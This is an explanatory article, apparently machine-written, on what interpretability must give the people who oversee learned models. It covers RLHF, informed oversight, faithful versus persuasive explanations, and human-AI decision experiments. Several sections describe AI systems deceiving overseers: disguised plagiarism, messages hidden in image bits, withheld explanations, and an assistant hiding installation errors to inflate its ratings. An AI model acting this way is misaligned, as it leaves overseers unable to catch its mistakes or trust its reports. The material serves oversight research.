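# What interpretability must mean when people oversee learned models

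## What does a person overseeing a learned model need from it?

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a person can understand what a model has produced and why. It matters most to people who have to do something with the output, such as a rater who scores a chatbot's answer or a doctor who decides whether to act on a program's diagnosis. Such a person is an overseer, someone whose judgment of a model's output, made alone or with tools, decides the model's reward or whether anyone acts on the output. An overseer who misreads outputs will approve some bad ones and reject some good ones. If the overseer's scores also train the model, it will be trained on those errors.

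### Loss, reward and human ratings

A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets them by changing them a little at a time to improve a score. The finished model's behaviour depends heavily on which score its builders chose.

Where the builders have examples with known answers, the score is usually a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the data. Training pushes it down. For a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ examples, the average loss is

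$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ might be the squared difference between the temperature that the model predicted and the one that a thermometer recorded. A forecast earns nothing here for reading well.

A reward is a number representing how good an output or action was, and reinforcement learning methods adjust a model to collect more of it. Maximising a reward is equivalent to minimising its negative, so the sign is unimportant, but it matters where the number comes from. A simple example is points in a video game, and even there the builders can get behaviour they did not intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) points out that a learner that finds a glitch worth many points will switch to exploiting it and ignore the rest of the game.

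For "a helpful answer" or "a good story" nobody knows how to write the formula, and so developers ask people. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which, in the summary of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. Raters look at two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number $r(x,y)$ that predicts the raters' choices, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula:

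$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a lead of 2 predicts that about 88% of them will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to produce answers with a high $r$, usually with a penalty for departing far from its original behavior. The raters take no part in this step. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) described the model of the raters' preferences as the reward function itself, and complained that developers had published very little about how they trained or evaluated such models.

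Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the raters' choices. Both approaches are part of "post-training", which follows a much larger stage of training on text, mostly from the web (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So a typical chatbot has been through both kinds of scoring, first a loss on existing text and then a reward that represents what people liked.

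Both scores cover only the cases that came up in training. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones that come up in use. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, gives the example of a classifier that learns "cat" from pictures of house cats and dogs. Nothing in those pictures settles whether a wild cat counts. Taylor and colleagues retell an old story, which they call a parable, about a network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well until researchers noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, and that the network was sorting the photographs by brightness. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich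 about his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

Testing the tank network on more photographs of the same kind would not have revealed its flaw. The researchers needed to know what the network was relying on, or at least which photographs its training had left ambiguous. MIRI would like a classifier to flag ambiguous cases and refer them to a person.

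### Two places for a person in the loop

A person can oversee a learned model during training, by labeling examples or rating outputs, or during use, by approving, correcting or stopping particular outputs. The overseer's judgments change the model's parameters only during training.

Much of the policy literature uses "oversight" only for systems already in use. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) defines it in this narrower sense, as people reducing risk while a system runs. They watch for malfunctions and for inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, then overwrite the output, take manual control or shut the system down. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. The overseer may be someone other than the user, such as a person who monitors a patient's conversation with a mental-health chatbot for signs of danger.

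Ditz and colleagues take four requirements for effective oversight from earlier research. Three concern the overseer's motives, power to intervene, and control over their own actions. Interpretability has to supply the fourth, "epistemic access", which means that the overseer knows enough about the system, and about what an intervention would do, to notice when something is wrong and tell when to intervene.

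An overseer who refuses everything he or she doesn't understand permanently gives up a large range of things that an AI system could do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made this point to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, with the example of a system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see how things turn out, or refuse it. The rater has the same dilemma, because consistently giving low scores to answers that he or she cannot verify teaches the model to stay within what the rater can check.

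A wrong approval in use lets one bad decision through, while a wrong rating that recurs in training becomes part of how the model behaves for everybody. The rater's blind spots also affect the approver, because training has already adjusted the model to satisfy a similar judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing safety research to AI agents, argues that such training concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

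*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, because those lower the model's score, but leaves the ones they miss. The argument isn't backed by a measured rate, but it needs very few assumptions.

### The informed oversight problem

Christiano named the difficulty, and Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states it formally. Agent A receives a task $x$ and produces an output $y$. Overseer B returns a score $B(x,y)$, its estimate of the output's true value $U(x,y)$. Training adjusts A to maximise the score. The aim is for A to maximise $U$ as far as its abilities allow.

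When does maximising the one amount to maximising the other? Arbital's answer is that B's score has to be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to A. One way to spell this out is to write $I_A$ for all the information that A's computation draws on, and to require that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(x,y) - B(x,y)\;\big|\;I_A\,\big] = c$$

with the same constant $c$ for every $y$ that A could produce. Then ranking outputs by expected score gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. B can make plenty of errors under this condition, provided that they look like noise from A's side. The harmful errors are those that correlate with something in $I_A$, because training can then find outputs that B overrates.

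B can be very clever and still fail to meet the condition. The standard example is original art. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write novels from a corpus of human ones. Even if it is much less intelligent than its human judge, it may copy a book and use a simple rewriting scheme to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two novels would see the copying at once. But the judge doesn't know which novel the system started from, and may have to search the whole corpus to find it.

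Suppose that A's best original story is worth 6 and B scores it at 6. A disguised copy of a classic is worth 0, since B wanted original work, but B scores it at 9 unless B spots the copying. If B catches a fraction $p$ of copies and gives those 0, a copy scores $9(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 6 whenever $p$ is below one third. So if B catches only one copy in four, training favors plagiarism over original work, even if B has excellent taste.

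Copied research is hard for experts to detect. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to judge such documents for novelty and feasibility. The 13 experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched one to one, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents did not credit their sources, and plagiarism detectors missed them. The sample is small, and reviewers told to look for similarity may find some that others would excuse. The study also did not test whether training on reviewers' scores would make the copying more common.

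Better searching would help with plagiarism, but not with another of Taylor and colleagues' examples. A draws pictures of cats, and B must make sure that the lowest-order bits of each picture, which ought to be random, carry no hidden message to a third party, C. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, and without C's private key, B cannot effectively tell the encrypted bits from random ones, however intelligent B is. As Arbital notes, B then has to give all the cat pictures the same score.

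If detection is rare but possible, B could increase the penalty for getting caught. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes making it inversely proportional to the probability of detection. In the numbers above, a penalty of $9/p$ lowers a copy's average score to $-9p$, which is negative for any $p$. If B catches one copy in a thousand, the penalty is 9,000. The scheme needs a check that catches every kind of forbidden output at least occasionally, and it needs A to respond correctly to a penalty it almost never receives. Saunders also identifies a side effect. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident than an essay on an obscure blog post is, so A would tend to write about the blog post, even if B would much rather read about Shakespeare.

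### Asking for an explanation as well

The natural remedy is to have A explain its outputs. Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's version, in which A produces a report along with each output. If the output is a story, the report could list the works that the story refers to or copies from.

Whether this helps depends on whether the missing evidence would raise or lower A's score. Another of Arbital's examples is a partly filled Sudoku grid that B values only if it belongs to a complete solution. B may be unable to tell, but A can show the complete solution, which raises A's score. According to a comment on the entry, the hidden message is the opposite case, because a short proof can show that a picture is bad but not that it is good. Plagiarism is much the same, since the only report that would settle the matter would make A lose its score.

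So B has to reward informative reports separately, but this brings back the problem. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers an agent whose score is the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Such an agent tends either to withhold explanations that would hurt it or to choose actions because they explain well. In the invented example, suppose B never spots an unconfessed copy and adds a bonus $b$ for a report that reveals something B would have missed. The original story scores 6, with no bonus because it has nothing to reveal. An unconfessed copy scores 9, and a confessed copy scores $b$. Training never selects the original story, whatever the value of $b$. It selects an unconfessed copy if $b$ is below 9 and a fully confessed one if $b$ is above 9.

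Saunders's fix is to reward each revelation only once and let B remember it. After the first one, copied stories score badly whether or not A reports the copying, so an original story scores higher. This works only if A's explanation exposes the whole class of tricks. If it exposes only one copied book, A can copy from another book in the library and collect the bonus again. Saunders adds that A may learn to carry out a deception long before it learns to explain one, and that B can't detect the problem in the meantime.

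B might instead look at the computation that produced the story. If A consulted an external library, B can read the log. If training stored the novel in A's parameters, there is no log, and B needs some way to read the parameters. According to Arbital, this approach requires B to understand something about how A works inside. If a tool or another model turns that computation into sentences for B, somebody had to choose how to score those sentences too.

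An overseer has two questions to ask about any output, including an explanation. The first is when the output is interpretable, which depends on what a person must be able to do with it to count as understanding it (perhaps predict the model's next answer). The second is what training selected the output for. Training selects an analysis of data because it accounts for the observed data, whatever the reader thinks of it, but selects an approval-trained agent's outputs because an overseer rates them highly. An overseer may not be able to tell from the wording alone which kind they are reading, because a model that reports what it has inferred will often give the same answer as one that reports what a person would believe on the same evidence.

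## When is a model's output interpretable to the person reading it?

An overseer can understand every word of an output and still not know whether to act on it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. But "understand" covers several abilities. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviews the research that called models interpretable and concludes that the word referred to more than one concept.

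An overseer needs at least five things. She must understand the words and be able to predict what the model would do in other cases. The reasons she reads must be the ones the model relied on, include everything that bears on her decision, and be possible to check in the time she has. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee the others, and some of them conflict.

Many systems don't need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of sorting letters by postal code, serving advertisements and avoiding aircraft collisions. Programs do all three without human intervention, either because errors have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the result. Interpretability is needed when the builders couldn't include everything they cared about in the score the system optimises. A clinical system might minimise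 cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Lipton's example is a hiring program that should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although nobody can directly optimise for the last two.

### Understanding the words and predicting the model

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with this invented formula:

$$S = 70 - 0.5D - 8L + 2A$$

$D$ is the percentage of the applicant's credit limit in use, $L$ is the number of late payments in the past two years, and $A$ is the average age of the applicant's accounts in years. The program approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has used 40% of his limit, has paid late once and has accounts that are three years old on average, so he scores 70 − 20 − 8 + 6 = 48, and the program refuses him. A loan officer, who can overrule the program, reads on her screen: "Refused. Main reason: high debt ratio."

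A loan officer may well misread the debt ratio. Many people take the term to mean the share of someone's income that goes to paying debts, but here it means debt as a share of a credit limit. An officer with the first meaning in mind might overrule the program because the applicant has a good salary, which the formula doesn't include.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. Anonymous or heavily processed inputs rule this out. Even familiar inputs can mislead. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Doctors have a similar problem with a picture that highlights the pixels behind a diagnosis. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point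 out that a radiologist needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a map of pixels leaves her to work that out.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour from what they see of it. In Lipton's strict version, the person must be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The loan officer could do that in under a minute with the formula, but not with the message on her screen.

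Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must find how to change the input to get a different output. The officer can use the formula to work out that the applicant would pass if he had used 36% of his limit or had never paid late. She could guess from the message alone that less debt would help, but not how much less, and she would not learn about the late payment.

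A formula of the same kind with 500 terms would be too long for anyone to work through by hand. Lipton therefore argues, against the common view, that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A large model can still make individual decisions that are easy to follow. A tree of yes-or-no questions ten levels deep can have 1,024 endings, but each applicant meets only ten questions, so an officer could follow any single refusal without understanding much of the whole tree. Size matters less for what-if questions, since even among 500 terms, the −8 beside late payments gives the effect of one more late payment.

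An officer who can predict the program perfectly may still not know whether its decisions are any good. Suppose the applicant owes $4,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. If the card company raises the limit to $12,500, his ratio of debt to limit falls from 40% to 32% and his score rises to 52. He gets the loan, though he owes as much as before. Lipton notes that people can game real credit ratings this way without becoming more able to repay.

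### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts defaults better but has too many parameters for anyone to work through. The bank also trains a second program on the reasons its officers used to write in refusal letters. This program gives "high debt ratio" as the reason for refusing the applicant, as the officers often did, although the network refused him mainly because of his postcode.

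The officer would probably find this explanation reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The bank's second program learned from examples of plausible reasons, and nothing in its training compared those reasons with what the network had done. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

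People sometimes give plausible explanations that hide their real reasons. Lipton cites reports by journalists and social scientists that attributing admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. An algorithm tuned to satisfy its readers could learn to produce the same sort of explanation, whether or not its developers meant it to.

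Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject the seemingly more objective test of whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Their counterexample is a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions even though the highlights have no connection to what the model relied on.

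Researchers can test faithfulness by intervening on the model instead. In an erasure test they delete the inputs that an explanation calls important and see whether the output changes. If $F(x)$ is the network's estimated probability of default for applicant $x$, and $r$ is the set of inputs that the explanation names, two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(r \text{ alone})$$

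A good explanation scores high on the first measure, comprehensiveness, and near zero on the second. Suppose the network gives the applicant a default probability of 0.80, which falls to 0.78 without the debt ratio and to 0.45 without the postcode. The explanation "high debt ratio" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, against 0.35 for "postcode", which shows the bank that its second program cited a factor that barely affected the network's prediction.

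The test can also fail because it assumes that each input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among three assumptions behind existing tests, but don't endorse it. If the network also has the applicant's street name, it may recover the neighbourhood from that. Deleting the postcode would then change the output very little, even though the network relies on the neighbourhood.

A second assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If this were true, researchers could reject any method that explains two such models differently. But if postcode and income always went together in the bank's records, a network that uses postcodes and one that uses incomes could agree on every past applicant and then disagree about a rich applicant from a poor street. The third assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar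 inputs only if its reasoning is similar.

Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so the two will diverge for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or group of inputs, rather than keep proving that each new method fails somewhere. The bank, for example, might find that its explanations are reliable for salaried applicants and poor for the self-employed. The same question applies to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, which is also an explanation and may not match the model's computation.

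### Why human ratings reward persuasion

The distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations comes largely from Herman (2017), *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or expectations, most often by simplifying. Any explanation short enough to read probably does this to some extent, so a persuasive explanation in Herman's sense isn't necessarily dishonest.

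If researchers choose explanations by how people respond to them, an explanation can score higher by sharing users' mistakes, because users trust a model more and understand it better when it matches their own view of the subject. Herman expects publication to make this worse, since methods with top scores get published and other researchers copy them, perhaps without knowing that the scores came from matching users' expectations.

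A little algebra shows the size of the effect. Let $f(x_i)$ be the model's output for case $i$, and let $g(x_i)$ be the output that a reader would infer from the explanation. A descriptive explanation minimises the squared differences between them. Herman sketches an extra term for the reader's expectation $u(x_i)$, with a weight $C$ between 0 and 1 for how far the reader trusts their own judgment over the explanation. Adding the two gives

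$$\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2 + C\sum_i \big(u(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

If the explanation is free to take any value for each case, the sum is smallest at

$$g(x_i) = \frac{f(x_i) + C\,u(x_i)}{1+C}$$

If the officer likes the applicant who scored 48 under the bank's first formula and expects him to score 60, then with $C = 0.5$ the best explanation by this measure implies a score of 52. The officer would conclude that the program had approved the applicant, when it had refused him.

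Herman writes the term $C$ down so that a developer can control it, for example by setting it to zero. Human ratings may bring in a similar term that nobody chose or can measure. Herman also suggests working in two steps. A developer first fits the most accurate explanation available, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and then cuts it down, perhaps to 10 levels, for a human reader. Anyone can count how many decisions the shorter tree gets wrong. The argument establishes that ratings can reward persuasion, but Herman ran no experiment to measure how often they do.

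### Everything that matters, in the time available

A faithful explanation covers what the model used, but the overseer may also need to know what it didn't use. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the hospital records, in which patients with asthma died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could wait for treatment, those patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

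Suppose a doctor asked why the model gave a patient a low risk score, and the answer was "history of asthma". She would understand this faithful answer and could predict that the next patient with asthma would also get a low score. But the explanation would leave out treatment because it wasn't among the model's inputs, so the doctor would have to supply that information herself. In the loan example, the bank's records might show a late payment that was actually the bank's error, and even a faithful account of the network's reasoning would not reveal the mistake.

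An overseer who is given more information needs more time to read it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list time among the factors that probably determine what kind of explanation a task needs. Someone at a hospital bedside must understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours or days. Expertise matters as well, because experts group details into larger units, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. For example, a clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, and so keep one thing in mind instead of two. Doshi-Velez and Kim present these factors as hypotheses to test experimentally.

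Checking becomes a formality when people have too little time to do it. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) observes that several coding agents, which are programs that write and run software, still ask people to approve commands they cannot realistically assess before answering, so someone who understood nothing could approve them just as well. Lumbroso distinguishes three grades of reason: a legible reason is one that a third party can read, a contestable reason comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and a verifiable reason can be checked against what the system does.

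The explanation "high debt ratio" is legible to the refused applicant, but he can't contest or verify it. "Refused at 40% of the credit limit; the program would have approved him at 36%" is contestable, and it becomes verifiable once the officer can enter 36 and run the program again, which takes a few seconds. Discussing a European right to an explanation, Lipton similarly holds that a useful explanation would make claims that could turn out to be false, and would offer a way to change the decision if they did.

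### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these requirements legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

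Article 14 requires that the system let its overseer understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also let her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. Neither article sets a measure of correct interpretation, such as the share of wrong refusals that a loan officer should catch.

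These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Do transparent models help people catch errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct experiments on simulatability. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, a formula much like the bank's.

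The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online. Some saw a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the formula with its weights, and the other half saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen apartments for which the two models agreed after rounding. Any difference among the four groups with a model therefore came from how the screen presented the model.

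After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though doing so would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake. The result held up in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

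An unfaithful explanation can't have caused this, because the formula on the screen was the model itself. Participants understood the model well enough to predict its output, but they apparently didn't notice that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and two further experiments support that explanation.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down a price before they saw the model at all, and could then revise it. This allowed a standard measure of how far people move toward advice:

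$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{second estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and revises the estimate to $1.15 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.75. This weight did not differ meaningfully between the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw one in the first two experiments, possibly because they had already looked at the apartment for themselves. In the fourth experiment, some participants also read a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

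So a simple warning about where to look helped more than full access to the model's workings. The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism study had a similar advantage, because they were told to search for earlier work. But somebody has to know in advance which kind of case is unusual, and an overseer's worst failures are likely to come from kinds that nobody thought of. The participants who received the warning were also members of the public doing a short online task for a flat $2.50, and a professional valuer might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once.

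### Explanations and team accuracy

In most earlier studies, explanations had seemed to help people make decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that, in the studies it reviewed, people with an AI's advice and explanations did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Here are four of the comparisons it collected; the apartment experiments are the source of the house-price figures.

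| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Guessing income category (accuracy) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Predicting house prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have beaten these teams. Anything that made people accept recommendations more often would therefore have raised their scores, so the gains didn't show that explanations had helped them tell good advice from bad.

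Bansal and colleagues set up a fairer test, with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as they were. The three tasks were judging whether a beer review was positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for reviews and a written argument for logic questions. The explanations came from an AI or from human experts, and some covered the runner-up as well as the recommended answer.

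The teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone in every condition, but explanations produced no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was correct or not. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations add 2 percentage points to people's accuracy when it is right and subtract 8 when it is wrong, the net effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.

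Explanations can weaken oversight even when their average effect is zero, because an overseer is there to catch the AI's mistakes. In this example, the explanations make the overseer worse at catching them. If her approvals also trained the model, the explanations would have raised the reward for its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this with adaptive explanations, which included support for the AI's second choice only when its confidence was low. There were hints that people's agreement with the AI moved in the right direction, but team accuracy didn't improve significantly. The method also depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. If the AI were confident and wrong, people would still see an explanation supporting only the wrong answer.

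The experiment tested whether readers could use explanations to check a recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that the results are not evidence of whether the explanations were faithful. The results are also a reason not to rely on simulation tests alone. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that proxy tasks, such as guessing a model's prediction, can lead to the wrong conclusion about which explanations improve decisions. In the apartment experiments, too, the people who predicted the model best were no better at using it.

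### Making people think before they accept

Perhaps the explanations were adequate and people weren't reading them properly. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this possibility with cognitive forcing functions, interface features that prompt people to think analytically. One common type makes users commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, much like the third apartment experiment. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance, or accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, compared with simply showing explanations.

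This suggests that an overseer's ability to check an output depends on the effort she makes as well as the material in front of her. But people tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them perform better. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy hard thinking. A bank that asked its loan officers which interface they preferred could easily choose the one that let more errors through. A developer who trained a model on such preferences would be selecting against the interfaces that made people think.

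### The same pattern with language models

All these experiments predate today's chatbots, and most used simple models with highlighted words or visible weights. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, so its explanations might be more useful or more misleading. According to Lumbroso's summary of a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations from language models again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources that people could check, or inconsistencies that they could notice in the explanation, helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

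Lumbroso also describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the beer-review experiment, traced the earlier failure to the form of the explanation. People relied too much on the AI when they were shown how much each input mattered. When they were shown similar examples instead, they made better decisions, and people working with the AI outperformed either alone. An example gives readers something to compare with the case in front of them, whereas a highlighted word only shows which part of the input the model supposedly used. The earlier result now looks more like a finding about certain kinds of explanation than about explanations in general.

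Lumbroso goes further and wants AI agents to record, with every important choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. A record passes his test if a second reader can use it to predict what the agent would do if the circumstances changed. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, with the written record as the explanation. The evidence for the proposal is thin. Lumbroso offers three episodes from his own work with AI systems, which he calls illustrations, and he ran no comparison.

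One of his examples does show what an overseer would gain. A coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report could be worded the same way whether it was a true account or a way to head off questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, the overseer can open that version and check. If the agent invented the reason, she has a good chance of finding out.

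## How does an analysis of data differ from an agent that says what its overseers want to hear?

An analysis of data and an approval-trained agent can produce the same sentence. They differ in the score that picked it. An analysis is a hypothesis $h$ that makes the observed data $d_1, \dots, d_n$ as probable as possible:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid h)$$

An approval-trained agent responds to an input $x$ with the output $y$ that has the highest expected rating $R$ from the overseer:

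$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Real training adds other terms, such as a penalty for complexity. But the first formula contains nothing about a reader, and the data affect the second only if the overseer looks at them.

*Introduction to inaccessible information* gives an example in which the true explanation is less convincing than a false one. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today because he refuses it every third day. People might more readily believe that he refuses it on cold days and that today is cold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone offers Bob ice cream on 30 days and he refuses every third time. Twelve of the days are cold, and 4 of his 10 refusals fall on them, so the cold-day rule gets 16 days right and 14 wrong. If each rule gives a probability of 95% to the outcome it predicts, the month's record is $19^{14}$ (about $8 \times 10^{17}$)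 times as probable under the third-day rule as under the cold-day rule. But a rater who sees only today's explanation might give the cold-day explanation 8 out of 10 and the third-day explanation 3. A model trained on her ratings would learn to give the cold-day explanation.

A rater who went through the whole month's record would count the 14 misses and change her ratings, and both scores would then favour the same explanation. The scores can favour different explanations when she doesn't have the record or can't understand it.

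A model can also learn from human judgments by minimising a loss. If the data are answers that people wrote, the hypothesis that best accounts for the data describes what people write. The model may therefore be a poor guide to what its labellers were describing, even if it is an excellent analysis of the labellers themselves.

### What raters see and what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training on human ratings maximises when the raters see only part of what happened. Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a sequence of events $s$, $o(s)$ for the part of it that the rater sees, and $B(s' \mid o)$ for the probability that she then gives to each sequence $s'$ that might have happened. Her ratings follow

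$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

If she sees everything, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$, and enough comparisons between pairs of sequences reveal $G$ up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. If she doesn't see everything, the standard method learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead and trains the model to maximise it.

Their example is an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees an error message gives a score of −5. A user who sees no message might think there is an 80% chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 20% chance that the installation failed, and so give 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. Hiding the message raises the score by 4 points, even though the installation still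 failed.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, since the behaviour looks better than it is. They also define overjustification, in which the model does the task less well in order to make a good impression, for instance by filling the screen with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if what raters see is fully determined by events, a model that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but falls short of the best possible $G$ must do at least one of these. There is an exception for a rater who knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences. Such a rater could rate the model correctly without watching it.

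The proof assumes ideal training with unlimited comparisons, but *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports much the same result in practice. In three tasks where actions raters couldn't see helped agents succeed, training for task success drove the rate of deception to nearly 100%.

### Intended and instrumental policies

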